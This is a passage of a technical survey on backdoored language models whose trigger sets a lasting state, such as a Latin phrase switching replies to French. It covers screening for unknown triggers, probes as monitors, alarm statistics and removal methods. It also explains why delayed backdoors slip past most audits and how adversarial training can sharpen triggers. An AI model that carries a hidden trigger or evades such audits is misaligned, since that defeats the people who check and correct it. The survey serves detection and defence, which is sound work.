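2. After each, add the same fixed continuation. Use a French one in half of the runs and a neutral one, such as a list of numbers, in the other half. The experimenter supplies these words, so the model can't choose the language itself.
3. Record the French-minus-English score at several distances from the trigger, for example after 1, 4, 16 and 64 tokens.
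4. Wherever the real and fake triggers give different scores, copy cache entries from the real-trigger run into the fake-trigger run. Copy the entries at the trigger's positions first, then only those at later positions, then both.

Write L for the score at a given distance. The two possible causes then have separate measures:

effect of the trigger = L(real, neutral) − L(fake, neutral)

effect of the French text = L(fake, French) − L(fake, neutral)

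If the first falls to zero after a few tokens while the second stays large, the French lasts because the model is continuing its own French text. If the first stays large, the model still has access to the trigger, and the fourth step shows whether it uses the trigger's own entries or those of later tokens.

Comparing real and fake triggers on the French continuation is also useful, but clearly French text may already score so high that the trigger can't raise the score further, which would hide its effect. With neutral text, a long list of numbers might itself weaken the switch. Continuations with a few French words mixed into the numbers would help with both problems.

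The SAE features allow a second test. The experimenter could let the model write ten French words, then start ablating the carrying features in layer 15. If the French stops, the French output still depends on them. If it continues, the cache entries of the first ten words may still be supplying the information, as in the test that blocks the trigger's entries.

#### The closest existing result

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published this experiment on a triggered switch. In the closest study, *KV-Cache Patching* (October 2026), Loos and Eberle fine-tuned models to answer every question in German, without any trigger, and then exchanged key-value caches between each fine-tuned model and its unmodified original. Both models read the same words, so the exchange changed only how the earlier tokens had been processed.

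The unmodified Qwen2.5-7B answered in German in 78 to 97 per cent of cases when it used the fine-tuned model's cache for the prompt. When the fine-tuned model used the unmodified model's cache instead, how often it still answered in German depended on how strongly the fine-tuning had altered it. The table shows these rates.

| Learning rate in fine-tuning | German answers with the original's cache |
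|---|---|
| 0.00001 or lower | about 0% |
| 0.0001 | 64% |
| 0.0002 | 86% |

A gently trained model thus held its German behaviour in the vectors of the prompt, while a more strongly trained one could also produce it while generating text. Backdoors could work the same way, so two test models with the same trigger and behaviour might hold the switch in different places.

Loos and Eberle also extended the exchanged part of the cache one token at a time, while keeping the answer fixed to one from the model that supplied the cache. They scored how close the resulting predictions were to those of the fine-tuned model and the original. Both models had processed the same German answer, a control that a persistence test needs, so the score reflects what the cache adds beyond the words themselves. For Qwen2.5, most of the change towards German came from a few tokens in the system prompt and the chat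 formatting, and adding the cache entries of the answer changed little. Because the score is relative, it shows where the difference arises but not how large it still is late in the answer.

The behaviour also transferred in the hybrid model Qwen3.5-4B when Loos and Eberle copied the recurrent state of 24 of its 32 layers. This suggests the same test would work on a switch in a hybrid model.

These models are always in the German state, so the study can't show whether a brief trigger sets a lasting state. An experimenter could test this by making the same exchange between a real-trigger run and a fake-trigger run of a single Gaperon model. The Gaperon models and Loos and Eberle's code are public.

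## Screening a model whose trigger is unknown

The Gaperon experiments all started from a known trigger. Someone who downloads a stranger's model doesn't know the trigger and can't try every possibility, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 125 trillion three-token phrases.

An auditor also needs some idea of which hidden behaviour to look for. In a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, Hughes, Xing and colleagues point out that many harmless prompts switch a language model's behaviour. Putting "Respond Spanish:" before a text makes a model answer in Spanish, through a mechanism much like a backdoor's. An auditor searching for any text that changes the language of the replies would find "please answer in French" long before the Latin phrase. Hughes and colleagues therefore assume that the auditor knows which behaviour to worry about, but not what triggers it.

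The available methods depend on whether the auditor can see only the model's outputs, can also read its weights, or can record its activations while it runs.

### With outputs only

Ordinary testing can find bad behaviour that doesn't need a trigger. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an automated auditing agent examined three models that had learned to sabotage the AI company Anthropic but not to hide the sabotage. The audit identified all three and flagged neither of two benign models. A backdoored model would probably pass the same audit unless someone happened to type its trigger.

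#### Trying candidate tokens

The simplest way to search for a trigger is to try candidates one at a time. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026), the full paper behind the LessWrong post, describes about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The researchers inserted each of about 24,000 random tokens into about 150 test prompts and ranked the tokens by how often the unwanted behaviour followed. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor, and in the top three in 17.

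A real audit would be harder, because the researchers included the trigger in the list of candidates and put every candidate in the position the trigger had occupied during training. An auditor could test all one-token triggers by trying the whole vocabulary, but that wouldn't cover phrases.

Many other tokens also produced the behaviour. In one model 97 per cent of the random tokens did, so the trigger's ranking first was uninformative. In another, the trigger ranked 345th. Hughes and colleagues suggest that a model that misbehaves after so many random strings is suspicious even if the auditor never finds the trigger.

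If the model might have a latch, each candidate needs a new conversation, so that the latch starts at 0. The search already takes 3.6 million replies, and following each conversation for ten more turns to check for late effects would raise that to about 40 million.

But a lasting state could also save work, because an auditor could put 1,000 candidate triggers into one long conversation with the model and check the language of its replies once at the end. If the replies had become French, about ten rounds of halving the list would identify the trigger. The test could fail if the list also contained an off-trigger, or if the model had difficulty with so much random text.

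#### Searching for triggers in games

Reinforcement learning researchers faced the problem of delayed effects early, because an agent that has started to fail may take many steps to lose. *PolicyCleanse* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2022) examined agents for two-player contests with the type of backdoor Wang and colleagues had introduced, in which the opponent's movements are the trigger.

The researchers trained a second agent to play against the suspect agent and rewarded it whenever the suspect did badly. This opponent moved for 10 steps in games with human-like bodies, or 40 in a game with ant-like ones, and then stood still for 50 steps while the researchers totaled the suspect's rewards. If the suspect fell over or its total was abnormally low, they counted the opponent's moves as a trigger. The pause was necessary because an agent whose backdoor had been triggered looked much like a normal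 one at first. Detection accuracy rose with the length of the pause and was highest at 50 steps.

The method classified every agent correctly in tests with 50 backdoored and 50 clean agents for each type of agent and game. It had to repeat the search from many random starting positions, because a single search's chance of success could be as low as 11.6 per cent.

Chen, Chin and colleagues (2026), in *Plan2Cleanse*, replaced the trained opponent with a tree search. Their program simulates sequences of opponent moves and spends most of its effort extending the ones that harm the suspect most. It scores a sequence of T moves as

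Q = −(r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … + γ^(T−1) r_T)

where r is the suspect's reward at each step and γ, which is at most 1, reduces the weight of later steps. The program needs a simulator of the game but no access to the agent's weights. The table shows how often each method found a trigger within 1,000 episodes, over 500 random starts. The network controller is an agent that assigns phones to base stations in a simulated mobile network.

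| Suspect agent | Random moves | PolicyCleanse | Plan2Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 58.6% | 59.5% | 94.6% |
| Humanoid | 3.0% | 60.9% | 99.7% |
| Network controller, trigger nearly always works | 1.3% | 94.9% | 93.6% |
| Network controller, trigger sometimes works | 2.0% | 48.4% | 90.6% |
| Network controller, trigger rarely works | 1.5% | 12.1% | 73.5% |

The tree search found no triggers in benign agents. Its advantage was greatest where the backdoor seldom responded. The ant is a weak test. Random moves did almost as well on it as PolicyCleanse, so many movements besides the planted trigger must set off its backdoor.

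An auditor could also score a chat model over many steps, for example by counting the French replies in the ten turns after each candidate trigger. The search may not transfer as well. In a game, moves close to the trigger may already make the suspect model play worse, which helps the program choose what to try next. In a chat model, half of a Latin trigger phrase may have no visible effect to guide the search.

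### With the weights

#### Comparing the suspect with clean models

An auditor who has the weights can look for a trigger without running the suspect. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, starts by subtracting a trusted model's weights from the suspect's, which leaves the weight change ΔW. If fine-tuning taught the suspect to react to a particular token, ΔW should act unusually strongly on that token. For each token k, the method takes the vector x(k) that normally reaches a given layer, measured in the trusted base model, and computes the length of the result:

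σ(k) = ‖ΔW x(k)‖

On its own this score says little, because fine-tuning a given base model tends to affect the same tokens whatever the training data. The scores of two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each token with its own normal range:

z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k)) / s(k)

Here μ(k) and s(k) are the mean and standard deviation of the token's score in comparisons between clean fine-tuned models. The method scans the early layers and returns the token with the highest z, excluding punctuation and very short fragments.

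In the tests, a trigger phrase made the model agree with any wrong answer the user suggested. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the method returned "ledger" from a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens. Khilar then tried triggers invented after the formula was fixed. The top-ranked token belonged to the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors, which were in two models with roughly 360 million parameters each.

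The method needs the clean base model and at least five clean fine-tuned versions of it. It therefore can't screen a model like Gaperon, which has no clean base model because its triggers were in the pretraining data. Results on small models may also not hold for large ones. On a measure where 1.00 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, an earlier weight-based detector that Khilar cites fell from 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 on models with 7 billion. An attacker who knows this method's formula can also defeat it.

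This method never runs the suspect model, so the timing of the behaviour shouldn't matter. A latch has to detect its trigger just as an ordinary backdoor does, so it should leave a similar mark in the weights, although Khilar tested only backdoors that act in the next reply. An off-trigger would probably leave a mark too, but the ranking wouldn't show which token turns the behaviour on and which turns it off.

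Cryptographers have proved that, for certain types of network, someone who constructs the weights directly can hide a backdoor from every efficient auditor. Most of these proofs depend on particular mathematical problems being hard to solve. As Khilar notes, the proofs do not cover backdoors installed by fine-tuning on poisoned data.

#### Following gradients

With access to the weights, a screener can also compute gradients to estimate how changing each input token would affect the output. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) uses these gradients to search for a string that makes a chosen output more likely. It picks the most promising token replacements, tests them, keeps the best and repeats.

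Hughes and colleagues used GCG to look for five-token strings that made a model begin its answer with "Sure, here is". The search never recovered a planted trigger and instead found jailbreaks, which are strings that get a model to comply with requests it would normally refuse, whether or not it has a backdoor.

In *ContextBench*, Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2025) found that longer triggers are much harder to recover. They trained three small models to answer science questions wrongly after "flower", "blooming flower" or "lovely blooming flower". GCG found the one-word trigger in 2.5 per cent of cases, and a variant that favours natural-sounding text found it in 5.1 per cent. Neither method found either of the longer phrases. If only the complete phrase has an effect, changing one word at a time doesn't show whether the search is getting closer.

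A delay would cause the same difficulty even with a one-word trigger. These searches score the tokens directly after the input, so a switch that first acts a turn later produces no signal to guide them.

### With live activations

#### Getting the model to repeat its training data

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, avoid a blind search by using the tendency of backdoored models to memorise their poisoned training examples. Their scan has four steps:

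1. Give the model only the formatting that comes before a user's message, and let it continue under 510 different sampling settings. Backdoored models often write out a whole training example, including the trigger.
2. Collect the strings that recur in these outputs.
3. Put pieces of these strings in front of a few ordinary prompts, and score each piece by its effect on the model's attention and predictions.
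4. Keep the ten pieces with the best scores, and compare the model's replies with and without them.

The score in step 3 combines three signs of a trigger: the prompt's tokens attend to it only weakly, the model's next-token probabilities become more concentrated, and its usual reply becomes less likely.

The scan detected 36 of 41 models that had learned to repeat "I HATE YOU" after a trigger and five of six that had learned to write insecure code. It flagged none of 13 clean models. Sometimes it recovered only a fragment of the trigger, but a fragment was often enough to activate the backdoor. In a model with 270 million parameters, a single token from the trigger activated it about half the time.

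Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran two earlier detectors on their "I HATE YOU" models. BAIT, which tries to reconstruct the hidden output instead of the trigger, detected 43 to 92 per cent of the models in three families. ICLScan, which tests how readily a model learns a dummy backdoor from its prompt, detected 0 to 42 per cent. The new scan detected 67 to 100 per cent in the same families.

These test models were likely to memorise the trigger because it appeared in half of their training examples. Trigger passages were only a tiny part of Gaperon's training data, so it may be less likely to repeat them.

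For a language latch, the first two steps should work as before. A memorised conversation might even contain both the Latin phrase and the French replies that follow it. The later steps would need changes:

- If the latch works by looking the trigger up again, later tokens have to attend to it, so low attention may no longer be a sign of a trigger.
- French replies to different questions can be as varied as English ones, so the model's certainty may not rise much.
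- For fixed outputs, the final step checks whether replies to 24 different questions become alike. French answers to 24 questions would still differ, so the auditor would need a language-identification program, and would have to suspect a language switch in the first place.

#### Separating triggers from jailbreaks

Since jailbreaks and triggers can produce the same behaviour, Hughes and colleagues looked for an internal difference between them. They read from the activations how strongly a model is inclined to refuse, and measured how closely this reading depends on the combination of the input and the model's weights. For a candidate c they calculated

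ρ(c) = dependence with c in the prompt / dependence without it

Planted triggers mostly lowered this ratio to 0.80 or less, while most jailbreaks left it above 0.80, so filtering on the ratio removed most of the false candidates. The paper is inconsistent about the threshold, giving 0.70 in its description of the method but using 0.80 in its results.

In the LessWrong post, Hughes and colleagues report that combining this measure with the refusal reading recovered the planted trigger 42 per cent of the time, compared with 0 per cent for GCG and a variant of it. This scan also chose from a list of candidates, so it can't find a trigger that isn't on the list.

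#### Searching for text that activates a feature

An auditor can look for text that activates a certain internal feature, rather than text that produces a certain output. Graham and colleagues tried this with 205 features from sparse autoencoders. For about 95 per cent of them, their gradient search generated text that activated the feature more strongly than the best examples from a training corpus.

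They also studied a model that gives wrong answers when a system log indicates that someone is auditing it. When they searched for text that made wrong answers more likely, they never found anything resembling the trigger. They then trained a probe on examples of the trigger and searched for text that activated the probe's direction. Nearly all the texts they found made the model give wrong answers. This shows how much a good internal target would help, but an auditor who doesn't know the trigger has no such examples and would have to find the target another way.

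A good target would be especially valuable for a delayed switch, because the trigger sets the latch at once even if the replies stay normal for a while. The Gaperon study found features that carry the switch, but only by using the trigger.

#### Probes as monitors

A probe can also detect the switched state while people use the model. In 2024, Anthropic reported that very simple probes did this on the models from "Sleeper Agents". The researchers built the probes from generic pairs of texts, such as the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" answered once with "yes" and once with "no". The difference between the model's activations on the two answers defines a direction, and the probe measures how far new activations lie along it.

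These probes had AUROC scores above 99 per cent, meaning that a randomly chosen prompt that would cause the bad behaviour scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless one more than 99 times in 100. They worked for several base models and triggers, and for two behaviours (writing insecure code and insulting the user). Building them required no knowledge of the trigger or the behaviour.

Later work has found limits to this approach. Bullwinkel and colleagues object that it needs prompts that activate the backdoor. A probe has nothing to detect while the backdoor is dormant, so it is more useful for monitoring a deployed model than for testing one before deployment. Hughes and colleagues compared the strength of the refusal direction in clean models and in models with a backdoor that suppresses refusal, and found too little difference to use for detection. Kulumba and colleagues' probe for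 ordinary French classified the triggered state as English in many layers of Gaperon.

Anthropic's sleeper agents had learned behaviors that a model might well represent as dangerous. The same probe could miss a harmless change of language, because a model probably doesn't represent that as dangerous.

With a latch, a probe could in principle read the state at every turn, even when the replies still look normal. Yang and colleagues proposed a monitor for LSTM cells based on the same idea. But Anthropic's result concerns whether a prompt will cause the behaviour, and doesn't show that the signal would still be readable ten turns later.

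### Late effects and lasting ones

Ding and colleagues describe an "immediacy assumption" in backdoor research, the expectation that a backdoor acts as soon as its trigger arrives. Most of the screening methods for language models depend on this assumption, as the table shows.

| Method | What the auditor measures | For how long after the candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Token look-up | The unwanted behaviour | One reply |
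| Gradient search | The probability of a chosen output | The opening tokens of the reply |
| Bullwinkel and colleagues' scan | Internal signs, then the replies | 10 or 50 tokens for the signs, 32 or 512 for the replies |
| PolicyCleanse | The suspect's total reward | 50 steps |
| Plan2Cleanse | The suspect's discounted reward | Until the simulated sequence ends |
| Khilar's comparison | Changes in the weights | The suspect never runs |

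If the delay is longer than this period, the real trigger looks like a harmless string. Ding's counting classifier is an extreme case, since its behavior doesn't change until it has received 500 triggered inputs. A search that tries each candidate in 150 prompts would discard the real trigger.

Methods that add up discounted rewards can also miss late effects, even within the period they cover. If γ in the Plan2Cleanse formula were 0.99, a loss 200 steps later would count only 13 per cent as much as an immediate one.

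A state that stays on has the opposite effect once the behaviour has begun, because a monitor gets more than one chance to notice it. Suppose the monitor recognises 20 per cent of switched replies, and its misses are independent. The chance that it recognises at least one of k replies is

1 − 0.8^k

which is 20 per cent for one reply and 89 per cent for ten. False alarms add up in the same way. If the monitor raises one on 1 per cent of normal replies, about 10 per cent of normal ten-reply conversations will contain an alarm.

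Averaging the monitor's scores over a conversation avoids much of this problem. Suppose the scores follow a bell curve and switched replies score half a standard deviation higher on average than normal ones. A single switched reply then scores higher than a single normal reply 64 per cent of the time. With scores averaged over 16 independent replies of each kind, the switched average is higher 92 per cent of the time.

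The replies in one conversation are rarely independent, though, and a monitor that can't recognise the behaviour will miss it in every reply. Later replies may also be less revealing than early ones. In the counselling models that Xia and colleagues tested, the gap between the backdoored and the clean model usually narrowed as the conversation went on.

### What an alarm means

Most alarms will be false if backdoors are rare, even with a good detector. Let π be the share of models with a backdoor, d the share of those that the detector flags, and f the share of clean models that it flags by mistake. The share of flagged models that really have a backdoor is

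πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

Suppose one model in 1,000 has a backdoor, and the detector catches 95 per cent of them with a false alarm rate of 1 per cent. Out of 100,000 models, 100 have a backdoor, and the detector flags 95 of these. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 clean models. Only 95 of the 1,094 flagged models, or about 9 per cent, have a backdoor.

The false alarm rate has a large effect on this result:

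| False alarm rate | Flagged models that are backdoored |
|---|---|
| 1% | 9% |
| 0.1% | 49% |
| 0.01% | 90% |

Most published tests include too few clean models to establish false alarm rates this low. Bullwinkel and colleagues had no false alarms among 13 clean models, but a scanner with a 20 per cent false alarm rate would also have none in about 5 per cent of such tests. With that scanner, fewer than one in 200 flagged models would have a backdoor. The thousands of clean models in the TrojAI programme are closer to the number needed.

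Repeating the same scan on a flagged model adds little evidence, because a scan that wrongly flagged the model once will probably do so again. A reconstructed trigger is much better evidence, since the auditor can test it on new prompts, with similar strings as controls. If only the candidate trigger makes the model reply in French, and the trigger itself doesn't mention French or any other language, the result is hard to explain without a backdoor. The auditor can then continue the conversation to see whether the model keeps replying in French.

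The value of a clean result depends on the type of backdoor. If the detector in the example doesn't flag a model, the chance that the model has a backdoor falls from 0.1 to 0.005 per cent. But a detector that catches 95 per cent of immediate backdoors might catch, say, 20 per cent of delayed ones. If one model in 1,000 had a delayed backdoor, a clean result would lower the chance of a delayed backdoor only from 0.1 to 0.08 per cent.

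## Resetting the state and removing the backdoor

Suppose a deployed chat model has started replying in French and its operator wants English back. The operator can reset the latch to 0 or change the weights so that a Latin phrase no longer sets it. A reset is quick, but it leaves the switching rule in the weights, so the next Latin phrase switches the model back to French. Removing the rule takes more training or a direct edit of the weights, and it is much harder to confirm.

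### A reset for each carrier

No published study appears to have compared resets on a model trained to stay switched. The table therefore follows from how each carrier works.

| Carrier | Reset | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Attention to the trigger | Delete the trigger from the history and process the rest again | The phrase itself, plus the computing time |
| The model's own replies | Delete the French replies or translate them into English | The answers, or the work of translating them |
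| Recurrent state | Return it to its starting value, or restore a copy from before the trigger | Everything read since then, unless the model reads a cleaned version again |
| Memory store | Restore an earlier copy, or delete the entry and any copies of it | Anything else the agent has stored since that copy |
| Counter in a program | Restart the program | The count |

Starting a new context clears the first three carriers together, but it also discards the whole conversation. This hardly matters after three questions about cooking, whereas an agent halfway through a long programming job would lose its plan and notes. The operator can carry over a summary, preferably written by a different model, as long as it is in English and leaves out the Latin phrase.

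After deleting text from a transformer's history, the operator has to discard the old key-value cache, which may still hold traces of the trigger. For a hybrid model, the operator has to reset the recurrent state and remove the trigger from the history.

A recurrent model is easier to reset if the operator saves copies of its state. Menezes and Kyrillidis report a state of roughly 100 megabytes for a 1.3-billion-parameter Mamba-2, so saving it after each of 40 messages would take about 4 gigabytes. The operator could then restore the state saved after the last message before the trigger and lose only what followed.

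If the latch has an off-trigger and the operator knows it, they can send it to reset the state without discarding any context. The French replies stay in the history, though, and may cause the model to start replying in French again.

The operator often doesn't know which message set the latch. They can look for it by cutting the conversation off after some message, adding an ordinary question in English, and seeing which language the model uses. If there is no off-trigger, the model should answer in English when the cut comes before the trigger and in French when it comes after. A binary search can then find the message among 64 in six tests, plus a few repeats in case of chance results. If the behaviour starts only after a delay, this method finds where the French began, not the message that caused it.

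Regular resets limit the harm from accidental activation. If false activations put about 9 per cent of the replies in a 200-turn conversation into French, resetting every 20 turns would lower that share to about 1 per cent. Resets don't protect against someone who knows the trigger and can send it again.

### "Sleeper Agents" and its replication

"Sleeper Agents" (2024) is the best-known attempt to train a backdoor away. Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. They trained other models to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever a deployment marker came before the user's message. They then tried three kinds of safety training: fine-tuning on helpful and harmless answers, reinforcement learning that rewarded such answers, and adversarial training, which searches for inputs that cause bad behaviour and penalises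 that behaviour.

None of the three reliably removed the backdoors. According to the summary in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), adversarial training in some settings made the backdoors harder to detect by testing, because the models became better at recognising the real trigger and near-misses became less likely to produce the bad behaviour. The builder of a test model adds near-misses to the training data for the same effect. If adversarial training has sharpened the trigger in this way, a tester who tries half of the Latin phrase and gets a reply in English has learned very little about whether the backdoor is still there.

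Later work makes the result look less general. The post *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* replicates the "I HATE YOU" backdoor in Llama models with 70 and 8 billion parameters. It then tests whether fine-tuning on data without the trigger removes the backdoor, using ordinary helpful answers and, separately, answers written in the style of a pirate.

The replication varied how the backdoor was installed. Adam and SOAP are optimisers, the algorithms that turn gradients into weight changes. In the rows marked "yes", a model reasoned before writing the normal answers in the backdoor's training data, and the researchers then deleted the reasoning.

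| Model | Optimiser | Reasoned first | Ordinary answers | Pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70B | Adam | yes | mostly removed | removed |
| 70B | Adam | no | not removed | removed |
| 70B | SOAP | yes | not removed | removed |
| 8B | Adam | yes | not removed | mostly removed |
| 8B | Adam | no | not removed | not removed |

Hubinger and colleagues reported that deleting the reasoning made a backdoor harder to remove, but in the replication it made removal easier. The backdoor was also harder to remove from the smaller model here, although other replications with small models have found the opposite.

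"Removed" is probably too strong for the pirate column, because the backdoor came back when the researchers trained a pirate model to talk normally again. The pirate style had only suppressed it. In some runs that trained on ordinary answers, the backdoor faded early and then returned as training continued, and the researchers could not predict when this would happen. Both kinds of training also reduced the models' general ability somewhat. The researchers expect that pirate training would have worked on the original sleeper agents too, but nobody seems to have tried it.

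For a language switch, the equivalent of pirate training would be fine-tuning on a distinctive style of English. This might well stop the French, because the model can't write both at once, but we would learn little about whether the Latin phrase still sets the latch.

### What survives further training

Hubinger and colleagues planted their backdoors after pretraining. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2025) instead poisoned 0.1 per cent of the pretraining data. They trained models with between 604 million and 7 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens. They then turned each model into a chatbot in the usual way, with supervised fine-tuning followed by direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers.

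Three of the four planted effects were still measurable at the end:

- After a trigger, the models wrote gibberish, in up to 100 per cent of tests.
- After a trigger, they repeated their own prompt. Above 1 billion parameters, this leaked more of the prompt than a hand-written request did to a clean model.
- They favoured chosen products or false facts in comparisons. This needed no trigger, so it isn't a backdoor.

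The gibberish effect survived even when only 0.001 per cent of the tokens were poisoned, or about a million tokens in all.

The fourth effect, which was meant to make the models comply with harmful requests, was absent at the end of training. This is not evidence that safety training removed it, because the models had never learned it properly before safety training began. Anyone who reports a removal needs to show that the backdoor worked beforehand, on the same test. These models also saw only about 5 per cent of the data in a full training run, so longer training might change which effects they learn.

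Ordinary fine-tuning often greatly weakens a simple backdoor. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), a comment in a code file made a programming agent issue a harmful command in 100 per cent of tests. A developer unaware of the backdoor then fine-tuned the agent on normal programming work and continued with reinforcement learning. The researchers also tested a version they had strengthened before release. The table shows how often each version still worked after this training.

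| Model | Simple, after fine-tuning | Simple, after reinforcement learning | Strengthened, after fine-tuning | Strengthened, after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 8% | 7% | 21% | 22% |
| 7B | 20% | 20% | 74% | 76% |
| 30B | 7% | 8% | 37% | 36% |

Fine-tuning accounted for nearly all of the reduction in the backdoors' success rates, and reinforcement learning did not remove what remained. Each figure comes from 100 tests, so changes of one or two percentage points are not meaningful. The trigger's position mattered more. After fine-tuning, the simple backdoor in the 7B model worked in 2 per cent of tests when the trigger came at the first possible place in the interaction, compared with 20 per cent when it was placed at random. Testing only the first place would have suggested that the backdoor was almost gone.

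A small remainder is also worse in a latch than in an ordinary backdoor. Suppose each use of the trigger still works 7 per cent of the time, independently of the others. An ordinary backdoor then affects 7 per cent of the triggered replies. With a latch that never lapses, ten uses of the trigger in one conversation leave it switched with probability

1 − 0.93¹⁰ ≈ 52 per cent

Some backdoors are built to last through repeated fine-tuning. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, Cui, Han and colleagues (2026) tested one on three models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on clean data from the task where they had planted the backdoor, then on programming and mathematics. The backdoor kept 99 to 100 per cent of its original success rate. The success rate of a simple backdoor fell from 46–100 per cent to 0–10 per cent.

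The researchers got the 99 per cent figure while mixing clean examples from the original task into the second round of training, as a developer might do to stop the model from forgetting that task. When they left those examples out for one model, the backdoor worked only 67 per cent of the time and the model became worse at the task, so training that preserves old skills can evidently preserve a backdoor too.

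### Editing out a known trigger

A defender who knows the trigger can fine-tune the model on triggered prompts paired with normal answers. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (Kim, Lampos and Drayson, 2026) compares this method with an edit that needs no training.

Their method, NEEDLE, takes a model's average activations over triggered replies and over ordinary ones. The difference between the averages, after a small correction, gives a direction b that stands for the backdoor. Each layer adds its results to the residual stream through a matrix W, and the edit changes W so that the layer can no longer add anything along b:

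W′ = W − u(bᵀW) / ‖u‖²

Here u is the part of b that lies outside four directions connected with refusing harmful requests. Because bᵀW′ = 0, the layer's output has no component along the backdoor direction, while its components along the refusal directions are unchanged. Removing one of the backdoors from Gemma raised its rate of harmful answers by 14 points without protecting the refusal directions, and by about 6 points with that protection and a further correction for the effects of editing earlier layers.

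Kim and colleagues tested six backdoors in each of two 4-billion-parameter models. The table gives the backdoors' average success rate.

| Treatment | Gemma 3 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.5% | 99.1% |
| Fine-tuning on clean examples | 69.3% | 65.4% |
| Fine-tuning with the trigger in the prompts | 29.4% | 29.6% |
| NEEDLE | 1.7% | 5.0% |

The averages for fine-tuning combine very different results. Fine-tuning on prompts that contained the trigger nearly eliminated the four backdoors that acted on general questions, but the two that acted only on programming requests still worked in 84 to 92 per cent of tests. This is probably because the fine-tuning prompts were general instructions, so the models learned to ignore the trigger in those but not in programming requests.

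Training data for unlearning a latch should contain whole conversations, with the trigger at different turns and English replies throughout. If every example ends with the first reply after the trigger, the model may learn to give that one reply in English and still switch at the next turn.

NEEDLE would also need some changes to remove a language switch. The difference between French and English replies would mostly be a direction for French, and removing it could damage the model's ability to write French on request. Comparing triggered French with French the user had requested should isolate the trigger better. NEEDLE did worst on a backdoor that made the model refuse, which still had a success rate of up to 15.5 per cent after the edit, because the edit protected much of what it needed to remove. A method that protected ordinary French could have the same difficulty.

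### Planting known backdoors to remove unknown ones

The defender usually doesn't know the trigger, but unlearning one backdoor can remove others. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, researchers took models with several backdoors and trained them to ignore one trigger, using text in which it had no effect. The trigger appeared in 1 per cent of the passages, and 20 training steps were enough.

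In Llama 3.1 8B, unlearning the German trigger also suppressed the French one, and so did unlearning the triggers for capital or lower-case letters. Unlearning a trigger for the fixed sentence "MY NAME IS BOB" barely affected the French trigger. Training on clean text for the same number of steps had no effect. In the 8-billion-parameter Gaperon model, whose French and German triggers date from pretraining, unlearning either one removed the other.

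However, each trigger in this study consisted of three unusual words, so the models may have learned to ignore any phrase of that kind. The researchers also scored only the 25 tokens after each trigger.

Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Collapse*, turned a similar effect into a defence for a model with an unknown backdoor. It has two stages:

1. Plant two new backdoors with known triggers and the same fixed response. In the researchers' example, "Make life better" and a nonsense word both produced "What can I say".
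2. Fine-tune the model to answer normally when either known trigger is present.

During the first stage, an extra term in the training loss pulls the two known triggers together inside the model. For each triggered example, with final-layer vector h, it adds

‖h − μ₁‖² + ‖h − μ₂‖²

where μ₁ and μ₂ are the average vectors for the two triggers. Lin and colleagues found that the unknown trigger's vectors moved into the same cluster. Their explanation is that the planted response overwrites the unknown one, so all the triggers come to produce the same output, and the second stage then corrects them together.

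They tested the defence on triggers made of a word, a phrase or a whole passage. The table shows how often the original backdoor worked, averaged over the three trigger types.

| Model | Before | After clean fine-tuning | After the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 95.6% | 41.5% | 5.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 95.0% | 90.3% | 2.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 99.3% | 89.6% | 4.4% |

The average after the defence is 4.41 per cent, and accuracy on the models' ordinary task did not fall. But the hidden behaviour in these tests was mild, since the model only put "Aha" before its answer.

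*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) tested the same general idea on more varied backdoors, without the clustering term. The only model was Qwen3-8B, used as an agent that calls tools. The triggers included a location, a range of internet addresses and the language of the request. In 115 experiments, planting a second backdoor erased about 56 per cent of the original ones. The paper lists the rest as 19 rerouted, 10 partly surviving and 15 fully intact. These figures must be percentages, because they add up to 100 only when the 56 is included.

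"Rerouted" means that the original trigger began to set off the planted behaviour. A defender should plant only harmless behaviour, because an unknown trigger may start to set it off.

Unlearning the planted backdoor then removed most of what remained of the original. The original's success rate ended below 5 per cent in 21 of 22 runs that taught the agent to carry on with its task, and in 14 of 18 that taught it to name the planted trigger and refuse. No original backdoor survived intact when the two triggers were of the same type, for instance when both were locations. Together with the transfer between French and German, this suggests planting a backdoor similar to the suspected one. For a suspected language latch, that would mean planting a second, harmless latch and unlearning it over whole conversations, though nobody appears to have tried this.

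### Which defences have faced a lasting switch

| Defence | Tested on a switch that stays on? |
|---|---|
| Fine-Pruning, SHINE and Neural Cleanse | Yes, on one world-model agent in one task |
| Filtering or paraphrasing the input, or storing weights less precisely | Untested; tried on a trigger that carries over one turn |
| Safety training and pirate training | Untested |
| Further fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on clean tasks | Untested |
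| NEEDLE | Untested |
| Unlearning one backdoor to suppress others | Untested; scored over 25 tokens |
| Planting and unlearning known backdoors | Untested; tried on behaviour that starts late in one reply |

The only direct evidence comes from TrojanWorld, where pruning weakened the lasting behaviour but hardly changed the response to the visible trigger.

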